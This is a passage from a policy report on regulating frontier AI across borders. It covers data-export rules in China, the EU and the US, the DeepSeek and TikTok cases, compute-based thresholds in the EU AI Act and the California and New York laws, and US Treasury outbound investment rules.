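| Fewer than 10,000 | No procedure | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | No procedure | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

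Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and telecoms networks, face stricter rules. Some transfers are exempt for everyone, including those needed to book a customer's flight, manage staff across borders or respond to an emergency. A company can also bring foreigners' personal information into China, process it and send it out again, as long as it adds no Chinese personal information or important data. A Chinese firm could use this exemption to label training data for a foreign AI developer.

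Exporting any amount of "important data" requires a security assessment. The term means data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked or misused it, and the data need not be about people. The definition is vague, but Pillsbury points out that the duty applies only once regulators have notified the company, or announced publicly, that they consider the data important. This gives companies some certainty, and it also lets officials bring a new kind of AI training data under control by adding it to a list.

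If Larkfield were a Chinese company with records of 12,000 patients, it would need a security assessment whether the laboratory was in Boston or Nairobi. Keeping the records on a server in Shanghai would not avoid this, because the regulator's guidance treats data as exported if someone abroad can search or download them.

### The European Union: protection abroad

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the transfer of even one patient's record to any country outside the European Economic Area, hostile or not. The easiest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country's law protects personal data about as well as EU law does. The Commission adopted one for Brazil in January 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *European Data Privacy Newsletter* (2026), so a European Larkfield could send records there without additional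 safeguards, though it would still need a lawful reason to share them.

China has no such decision. A company sending data there must normally provide binding safeguards under Article 46, usually through standard contract clauses. Since a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, it must also check whether the recipient country's authorities could override those safeguards. A Chinese laboratory can sign the clauses, but it cannot use them to refuse a lawful demand from its own government.

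Remote access to data by a separate company abroad also counts as a transfer, even if the company belongs to the same group. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff of related companies in China could access European users' data remotely and TikTok had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok appealed.

### The actions against DeepSeek

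DeepSeek is a Chinese AI laboratory whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. The company collects what users type, their chat histories, the files they upload and their location, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores*. In January, Italy's regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea suspended new downloads in February but allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy policy.

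The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) found that DeepSeek was breaching Article 46. On 6 May 2025, the commissioner asked the company to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop the data transfers or make them lawful. DeepSeek did none of these, and it had no EU branch for the commissioner to act against, so in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The two companies had to review the report but could decide for themselves whether to block the app.

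DeepSeek's downloads rose by 960% when pressure from regulators was at its height, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. That seems to be a global figure, so it does not show how many people in Italy or Germany gave up the app, but it suggests that data regulators in a few countries can do little to slow a popular model elsewhere.

IAPP also questions whether DeepSeek "transferred" anything. European regulators' joint guidelines define a transfer as one organisation sending data to another organisation abroad. A user in Munich who types into DeepSeek's app gives data directly to a Chinese company, with no European exporter in between. On that reading, Berlin relied on the wrong article. The rest of the GDPR would still apply, because DeepSeek offers its service to people in Germany.

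These actions concerned the app. DeepSeek also publishes its model weights, and a German company can run them on its own servers without sending any data to China. Data-transfer rules do not restrict this, however capable the model is.

### What the rules catch in an AI business

Rules on data transfers most obviously apply to an AI company's user logs, since people tell chatbots about their health, money and work. They can also apply to training sets. In one of the American rule's examples, a company that runs self-driving cars in the United States licenses the cars' location data to its Chinese parent for AI development. The rule prohibits this, even though the companies belong to the same group.

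The rules also affect hiring. In another American example, a financial company hires a data scientist in a country of concern to develop an AI assistant and allows the scientist to download customers' financial records in bulk. This is a restricted transaction, so the company must meet the security requirements before it gives the scientist access.

But the American rule does not always cover access through a middleman. Suppose Larkfield were an American company and stored its records with a Portuguese cloud company, which then hired a database administrator in Shanghai. Neither contract would violate the rule unless Larkfield had arranged this to evade it. Under the European regulators' guidelines, the administrator's access would not be a transfer either, because the administrator works for the cloud company itself. The cloud company would still have to keep the records secure.

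The largest gap concerns the model. Suppose Larkfield trains a model on two million patient records and then sends the weights abroad. The recipient gets no records, but it does get a model that can summarise hospital notes, which is much of what the records were worth to Larkfield.

The American rule addresses part of this problem with the example of a chatbot that can reproduce health data from its training set when prompted. Licensing that chatbot to a covered person is prohibited data brokerage if the company knew or should have known that it could do this. If the model cannot reproduce the records, this reasoning does not apply. European regulators took a similar view in December 2024, when they said that a model is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant.

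As a result, the better a developer is at stopping its model from memorising patients' details, the more freely it can export what the model learned from their data. That makes sense as privacy law, because the patients are safer, but it does little for a government that wants to keep the capability in the country. This is one reason China's draft export catalogue would control some models according to the data used to train them.

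Some of the most valuable training data contain no personal information. AI developers now buy "reinforcement learning environments", which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and receives a score. An environment for programming might contain a company's old code with its bugs restored, plus the fixes its engineers made. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including these environments, to Chinese laboratories, and identifies at least nine sellers. Some reportedly sell products that leading American laboratories have already tried, which saves the Chinese buyers time and computing power.

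The Data Security Program excludes data that do not relate to an individual. An American company can therefore sell a Chinese laboratory training data that make its model better at finding software flaws, but not the location histories of more than 1,000 American phones. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that policymakers have concentrated on chips and ignored the companies that build training data. Dagher also argues that policymakers could use existing law to stop sales of such training data.

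### TikTok: from a deal to data to ownership

The American government has tried several of these approaches on TikTok. The company holds data on a large share of Americans, and its recommendation algorithm, an AI system, decides which videos each user sees. Officials feared that China's government could obtain the data or influence the algorithm.

The case began in November 2017, when TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, for about $1 billion. ByteDance did not notify CFIUS, and in 2018 it merged the app into TikTok. CFIUS opened a review only in late 2019. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American operations and separately tried to ban the app.

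Neither order worked, because courts blocked the ban and ByteDance challenged the sale order. ByteDance argued that the government was using a three-year-old purchase of a different business to force the sale of one that ByteDance had largely built itself. The two sides put the case on hold and negotiated. By then, a review of the Musical.ly deal was poorly suited to the problem, which was ByteDance's continuing control of a much larger app.

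ByteDance responded by moving American users' data without changing TikTok's ownership. Under Project Texas, which took shape in 2022, TikTok began routing these users' traffic to servers run by Oracle, the Texas-based cloud company. A separate American subsidiary would control access to the data, and Oracle would inspect the app's source code. In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that employees had improperly obtained American journalists' data while looking for the source of leaks.

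Officials decided that the plan was not enough. Storing data in Texas could limit who read it, but some would still flow to ByteDance, and the company's engineers in China would still develop the algorithm that determined what Americans watched. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey cites a Justice Department official's declaration that inspecting the source code could not establish whether TikTok's features would serve commercial or malicious ends. The letter adds that a more thorough inspection would delay updates to the app.

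In April 2024, Congress passed a law on TikTok's ownership. ByteDance had until 19 January 2025 to sell the app, or app stores and web hosts would have to drop it. ByteDance could keep a stake of less than 20%. The law also barred any continuing operational relationship between ByteDance and the new owners, including cooperation on the algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, mainly because of the government's concerns about data collection. But after Trump returned to office, he repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it.

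TikTok closed a deal on 22 January 2026 to form a new US joint venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each took 15%, other investors took about 35%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban*. Oracle stores the data and reviews the code, and the venture is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Silver Lake's announcement says the venture will also follow CISA's security requirements for restricted transactions, which were written for the Data Security Program.

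Fortune (2026) noted that the deal looks much like the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The main difference is that Americans now own most of the business. It is less clear whether the deal ends ByteDance's operational role, as the 2024 law requires. Congress let the president decide what counts as sufficient separation, and Trump has said that the deal qualifies.

Some members of Congress are not convinced by TikTok's joint venture deal. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asks whether Americans' data are secure and whether China still has influence over the algorithm (*US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress*, The Business Times). TikTok's American security chief was due to appear at a committee event in August 2026, but the company pulled out. It is now due to answer lawmakers' questions on 15 December, according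 to Kommersant (2026), which cites the technology news site The Information.

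## How can a law tell which AI projects are at the frontier?

The dispute over TikTok was about ownership and data, not how capable the app's algorithm was. A capability-based rule needs something officials can measure in a model or its developer, preferably before the model is in use. Lawmakers have five main options.

| Measure | What it captures | When officials can know it | Who can check it |
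|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The computation that went into the model | Roughly before training, more exactly afterwards | The developer and whoever rents out the chips; outsiders can only estimate |
| Parameter count | The model's size | Once the developer has designed it | Anyone who holds the weights |
| Benchmark rank | Performance compared with rival models | After training, usually after release | Anyone who can use the model |
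| Tested dangerous capability | Ability to help with a specified harm, such as making a biological weapon | Late in training or afterwards | Specialists with close access to the model |
| Developer's size or spending | The company's resources | After the end of the financial year | Auditors and tax authorities |

Compute and parameter counts are available early but describe only what went into a model, while rankings and safety tests, which describe what it can do, come late.

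### Counting the arithmetic

Most laws use training compute, which a developer can estimate from two numbers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter. In training, the computer also has to correct the model's errors, which takes about four more: two to trace the error back through the model's layers, and two to work out how to change each parameter. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

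training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so only some of its parameters are active for each token. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of such models, follows the European Commission's method and counts only the active parameters.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese laboratory released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

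6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

| Threshold | Where it appears | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | US outbound rule (notice) | About 33 times the threshold |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; US outbound rule (prohibition) | About a third of the threshold |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York laws; China's draft export rule | About a thirtieth of the threshold |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total. Anyone who mistakenly put that number into the formula would get 6 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the model was well over the European threshold.

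In a second method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. In one small training stage that *Thomson* describes, 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds, or about three hours. Each could do 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieved 30% of that, which gives 1.15 × 10²⁰ operations in total. An inspector who doubts the 30% can use 100% instead to get a ceiling. For the largest model in the report, the estimate is 4.6 × 10²³ and the ceiling is 7.1 × 10²³, so the developer can show that the model is below 10²⁵ without relying on the efficiency figure.

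The inspector would still have to trust the developer about which chips ran and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records could help, because they show how many chips a customer used. Software can also recognise AI training from its use of power and network bandwidth, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. Neither method covers a developer that owns its data centre and keeps the records to itself.

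Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, but with large errors. The research organisation Epoch AI tried this on models whose training compute it knew and was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the European threshold, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

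### Size, rank and danger

If a model's weights are public, its parameter count is easier to verify than its compute, because anyone can count the parameters in the file. Developers of closed models often keep the count secret. The count also doesn't reflect how long the model trained or how good the data were. Bommasani and colleagues' March 2025 list of notable frontier models included Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, far below the two trillion set in one of China's three draft tests. A developer could also enlarge a mixture-of-experts model by adding sub-networks that each handle little of the work, so a high count does not necessarily mean high capability.

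The list also includes DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. Unless R1's extra training used twice as much computation as V3's original run, R1 was below the European threshold of 10²⁵ and much further below the 10²⁶ threshold in the California and New York laws, even though these experts placed it at the frontier.

Benchmark rank would have caught such a model, because it measures results, but it creates other problems for a regulator. A developer has no rank to report while it is still deciding whether to train a model, and a laboratory that uses its best model only internally may never appear on a public leaderboard. A model can also drop out of the top ten when better ones come out, although it is no less dangerous than before. The law would also need to name a test, and developers could then train for it. Some kinds of AI have no suitable test. Epoch found no standard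 benchmarks for leading image and video models and had to use users' preferences instead.

Tests of dangerous capability come closest to measuring what a safety law is meant to prevent. Evaluators might check whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen or can break into a protected network on its own. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes internal policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that already require stronger safeguards when a model passes a capability threshold. But evaluators can miss an ability because they prompted the model poorly or lacked the right tools, and a later user may find it. Using these tests to decide which companies the law covers would also be difficult in practice, because somebody would have to run expensive tests on a great many models to find out which ones needed testing.

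A company's size is the easiest of the five to check, because accountants already measure it, but it is also the least directly related to the model. Revenue can come from selling advertisements or groceries, and a well-funded laboratory may have almost none. In April 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, an American laboratory with no product on sale, at about $32 billion. Spending on computing power is more directly related to the model, but companies do not usually publish it for each model.

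### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for using compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that regulators should use it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but should not decide from compute alone which safeguards a model needs. Compute tends to rise with capability, is known to developers before they release a model, and is inexpensive to measure. A high threshold also spares small companies, since training at that scale is expensive. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

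Ansari gives a related reason to govern compute rather than data or algorithms. Governments have some chance of detecting large training runs, which need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. They can also deny someone chips much more easily than ideas.

On this view, errors in the filter are acceptable as long as the models it selects are then tested. If it selects a harmless model, the developer does some extra paperwork and the tests find no danger. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold is a worse problem, and the three laws below differ considerably in how they handle it.

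### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

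A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in the second tier. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and it can try to show that the model does not belong there. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in that tier, but it must first notice the model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this with ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10²⁴ operations.

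The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce risks and, in serious cases, require it to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

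In late August 2026, the office went further and sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers, whom the Commission has not named, about safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also reports that researchers and campaign groups complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including claims about compute.

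### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law also divides frontier developers by revenue. All of them must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. "Large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

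New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two thresholds. The bill text (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

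New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Large developers can already use the state's registration portal, and the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵, as a presumption | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
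| Developer test for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million revenue, with affiliates | Over $500 million revenue, with affiliates |
| Route for a dangerous model below the threshold | Commission can designate it | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Main maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
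| Status in December 2026 | In force; enforcement since August | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The two state laws use tests of dangerous capability after compute and revenue have determined which developers must write a safety plan. In the plan, each developer must define its own capability thresholds and explain how it assesses whether a model has passed them. Regulators therefore don't have to test every model, but a developer could set lenient thresholds. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law that also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits.

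No federal law sets comparable duties or overrides these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at stopping state-by-state AI regulation, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the administration's March 2026 policy framework does not override state law either, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

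That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. It would also impose federal duties, including an independent audit every six months, on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The main proposal to displace the states would therefore still use their revenue test. Democrats won both houses in November, but as of 1 December it was unclear what kind of AI law they would pursue, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

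### What happens when a foreigner buys the developer

These laws apply regardless of the nationality of a developer's owners. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

An acquisition can still change a developer's duties under the state laws. Suppose Larkfield is American, earns $20 million a year and has trained its new model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. In New York, it would have to publish a basic report on the model and report any critical incident within 72 hours, but it would not need a safety plan. It would also face little risk of a fine, because the main penalties in both states apply only to large developers.

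Suppose the foreign technology company raises its offer and buys all of Larkfield. New York defines an affiliate as anyone who controls a company, is under its control or shares a controller with it. If the buyer earned $10 billion last year, Larkfield would become a large frontier developer, even though its staff and model hadn't changed. It would have to write and follow a safety plan, register with the state, help pay for the regulator and send in regular assessments of internal use, and it could be fined if it didn't. An American buyer of the same size would have the same effect.

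The original offer, for a fifth of the shares, would probably change nothing unless it came with enough vetoes to count as control, a term the New York law does not define. If an investment fund controlled Larkfield and several unrelated companies, all of them would be under common control and their revenues would count together. Conversely, a large company could relieve its laboratory of the heavier duties by selling it to a small buyer, even if the model stayed in use.

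New York requires a privately held large developer to list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and to renew its disclosure when the ownership of a frontier model changes. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) does not require developers to state the owners' nationality. If the developer or its ultimate parent is listed on a stock exchange, the developer has to name only owners of 50% or more. A foreign state fund that owned 20% of a private laboratory would therefore appear in the filing, but might not after the laboratory went public.

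These laws were not designed to control who obtains a capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* criticises compute thresholds and developers' own safety frameworks for concentrating on what the developer must do and barely addressing who may use the result.

### How a capable model can stay below the line

The simplest objection to a compute threshold is that capability doesn't come only from a bigger initial training run. Developers also improve a finished model through post-training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning on scored tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computation in its initial training than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch's estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations if training compute had kept growing as it did across earlier GPT models.

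New York's law counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes toward a model's training compute, along with the original run, and the AI Act also counts computation meant to improve a model before its release. Cases are harder when one company modifies another's model. If a large laboratory publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and Larkfield fine-tunes it for hospitals, Larkfield's version would seem to be a frontier model under the New York law, because the count includes the original training. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. Larkfield used only a little, so on a plain reading it would have no duties as a developer. The result is similar in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's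 model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

That is a sensible way to protect small businesses from rules meant for large companies. It also means that someone could use very little compute to remove the safety training from a powerful open model and have no obligations to the regulator under these rules.

Distillation is another way around a threshold. A developer has a strong model answer many questions and trains a smaller one to imitate the answers, so the smaller model gains abilities that would have taken much more computation to develop from scratch. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the version of the law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, even if it was below 10²⁶. The amended text dropped that test.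 The AI Act counts the computation a developer uses to generate training data, which would include producing the strong model's answers, but that takes far less computation than training the strong model.

Even an accurate count of training computation misses the computation a model uses at run time. Many models now write out a long series of steps before they answer, which uses computation each time, and they often do better on hard problems when they can write more. By the same arithmetic as before, running DeepSeek-V3 takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so after about 44 trillion tokens its users would have used as much computation to run it as DeepSeek used to train it. The same model, with the same training figure, can be well below the frontier when it uses little run-time computation and close to it when it uses a lot. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares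 compute thresholds in the EU and the United States, finds that none of them attaches a duty to run-time computation.

*Beyond Training* also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify another technique, model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a model it has already trained instead of training a new one from scratch. All of these methods have legitimate uses, and most developers adopt them because they save money. A threshold can therefore miss capable models even when nobody is trying to avoid it.

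### How many models will pass the thresholds?

Compute thresholds also have the opposite problem, because more and more models pass a fixed number as chips improve and budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives middle estimates of 165 publicly released models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (90% range 45 to 148). At the time of the forecast, in April 2025, there were about 30 above 10²⁵ and about 2 above 10²⁶.

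They began with the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold each year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided that share among large and small models in the proportions found in data from 2017 to 2023. The result depends heavily on those proportions. If companies put more of their computation into running models, or into a few enormous training runs, fewer models will pass.

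Epoch counted 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. The list runs only to mid-2025, so it supports the forecast's starting point but gives very little evidence about whether the forecast is coming true. To get from 33 to 165 by the end of 2028, developers would have to release slightly more than three such models a month. They released about two a month in 2024, and the forecast assumes that the pace will rise.

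Epoch AI's list has only two models with training compute estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is more speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its slow scenario gave about 10 and its fast scenario about 80. Counting is getting harder because leading developers publish so little about training. Only nine of the 33 estimates above 10²⁵ FLOP have Epoch's "high-precision" label.

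The number of models matters for foreign investment as well as for safety, because the EU's new screening law uses the AI Act's definition of systemic risk to decide which AI companies a foreigner needs permission to buy into. If 165 models pass 10²⁵ instead of 33, many more investments could need authorisation after January 2028, including some in companies that are far from the frontier by then. The Commission can raise the threshold, but the AI Act has no formula for raising it automatically. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

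Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold. If a law covered only models whose training runs were within a factor of ten of the largest so far, it would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which one office could plausibly supervise. Developers would find this threshold harder to plan around, because a rival's secret training run could move it. Its suitability also depends on the law's aim. A government that wants to protect its country's lead has good reason to stop worrying about a model once better ones are common. That reasoning doesn't apply if the concern is AI-assisted biological weapons, since a model that could help make one in 2026 can still help in 2028.

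### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers instead of particular models addresses many of these difficulties. Regulators would not need to decide whether a fine-tuned version is a new model, or how to count the computation behind a reasoning system. They would also have a short, slowly changing list of companies near the frontier to track, instead of a list of models that grows every month.

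The proposal has another advantage if the danger arises before release. A laboratory may use an unreleased model to write its own software, and thieves may steal the model's weights. These risks depend on the company's security and management, which apply to all of its models. California and New York have accepted part of this argument by requiring large developers to report on internal use.

It also fits how investors buy AI companies. The buyer of a laboratory gets its engineers, unpublished methods and plans for the next model, none of which can be measured in compute. A test based only on finished models could miss a company whose next model will be its first important one.

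Critics reply that a company's size doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. ESM3 shows that a biology model trained with modest compute might cause concern, and Larkfield has sixty employees. A revenue test is especially crude, as Safe Superintelligence illustrates. Annual spending on AI research would be a better test of who is near the frontier, and the original New York law used a similar test, covering companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. But as training gets cheaper, companies can reach the same capability while spending less, and a government would need access to private accounts to check their spending.

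Open weights raise a different problem. Once a developer has published a model, other people can modify and run it, and the original company's duties do not pass to them. A law aimed only at large developers would do little to control what those people do with the model. Most model-based laws have the same weakness in practice, as the example of Larkfield's fine-tuned model shows, but they could at least be extended to cover whoever modifies the model.

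A developer-based law also has to define "developer". A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue and a customer-service chatbot should presumably not have to write a plan for preventing biological attacks. To exclude it, the law needs a test of what the company builds, based on compute or capability. California and New York combine compute with revenue, so a company has the heavier duties only if it has a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and group revenue above $500 million. This keeps the number of companies small and the rules fairly predictable, but a dangerous project can avoid those duties if either test wrongly excludes it. Applying the duties to anyone who met either test would catch more dangerous projects, but also many more harmless ones.

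## Why does the United States propose to drop capability thresholds from its outbound investment rules?

California and New York kept a compute threshold despite its faults and added a revenue test. In October 2026, the US Treasury instead proposed replacing the thresholds in its outbound rules with a ban on investing in nearly every Chinese AI developer. Treasury is right that thresholds miss some advanced models, but that alone doesn't justify such a broad ban.

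### The rule in force

The current rules, Part 850 of Title 31 of the federal regulations, took effect on 2 January 2025 and carry out an executive order that President Biden signed in August 2023. They bind American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone who is in the United States. An American parent company must also file notice when a foreign company it controls makes an investment that would require notice from an American, and it must take all reasonable steps to prevent that company from making investments that would be prohibited for an American.

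Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) lists several kinds of deal that the rules cover when an American makes them: buying shares, making a loan that converts into shares, entering a joint venture, building a new business in China, or joining a foreign fund that is likely to invest in Chinese technology. Buying a product is not on the list, so the rules would place no duty on an American hospital that used a Chinese Larkfield's software.

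The other party must be a "covered foreign person", meaning a company that does listed work in semiconductors, quantum technology or AI and has close enough ties to China, Hong Kong or Macau. A company registered elsewhere can qualify if Chinese persons own half of it. A holding company can also qualify if it gets most of its revenue or profit from Chinese companies doing the listed work.

The table shows how the current rules and the proposal treat a private investment in such a company, depending on the AI it develops.

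| What the company develops | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that the company intends for such use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI designed for military, intelligence or surveillance use among other things | Notice | Prohibited |
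| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (trial break-ins to find weaknesses) or the control of robots | Notice | Prohibited |
| Any other model trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notice | Prohibited |
| Any other AI product | Not covered | Prohibited |

Treasury prohibited investment only in work that posed "a particularly acute national security threat". It required notice of investment in work that might merely contribute to the threat, so that officials could see where American money was going. The compute thresholds extended the rules to general-purpose models that might be useful to an army but had no declared military purpose.

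Treasury found the thresholds hard to choose. The draft of U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies* (2024) offered 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations as candidates for the main prohibition, and the final rule of the same name adopted 10²⁵, with a lower threshold of 10²⁴ for biological models. Biden's separate order on AI safety had required reporting at 10²⁶ for general models and 10²³ for biological ones, so Treasury was ten times stricter on general models and ten times more lenient on biological ones. The biological threshold is lower than the general one because a model trained on genomes or proteins can become useful, or dangerous, with much less computation than a chatbot needs. A Chinese equivalent of ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, would be right at Treasury's threshold.

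The tests of use were also hard to apply, partly because an investor cannot easily find out what a start-up's founders intend. During the 2024 consultation, the US-China Business Council (2024), which represents American companies that do business in China, asked Treasury to explain what "intended use" and "exclusive use" meant and to publish technical criteria that a company could check an AI system against.

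### About 100 notices and one fine

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the programme received about 100 notices in roughly its first 21 months, or fewer than five a month for semiconductors and AI together. The notices came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. Their number is a poor measure of how many deals the rules stopped, because an investor who drops a prohibited deal has nothing to file. Treasury also published answers to more than 50 common questions.

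Officials were following up on deals within months. According to Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025), Treasury was questioning venture capital and private equity firms by May 2025, and had reportedly asked Benchmark about its stake in Manus.

The first fine was for a much smaller deal. On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The fund belonged to Amidi, the American parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play Tech Center. Amidi did not notify Treasury, which found the deal through its own monitoring and fined the company $200,000. Accounts differ on the date of the penalty because Treasury imposed it in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Issues First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program*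 (2026), which follows Treasury's press release.

The fine was more than twice the investment, but only a little over half the maximum. The maximum is currently $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The investment seems to have been legal, and Amidi's offence was failing to report it.

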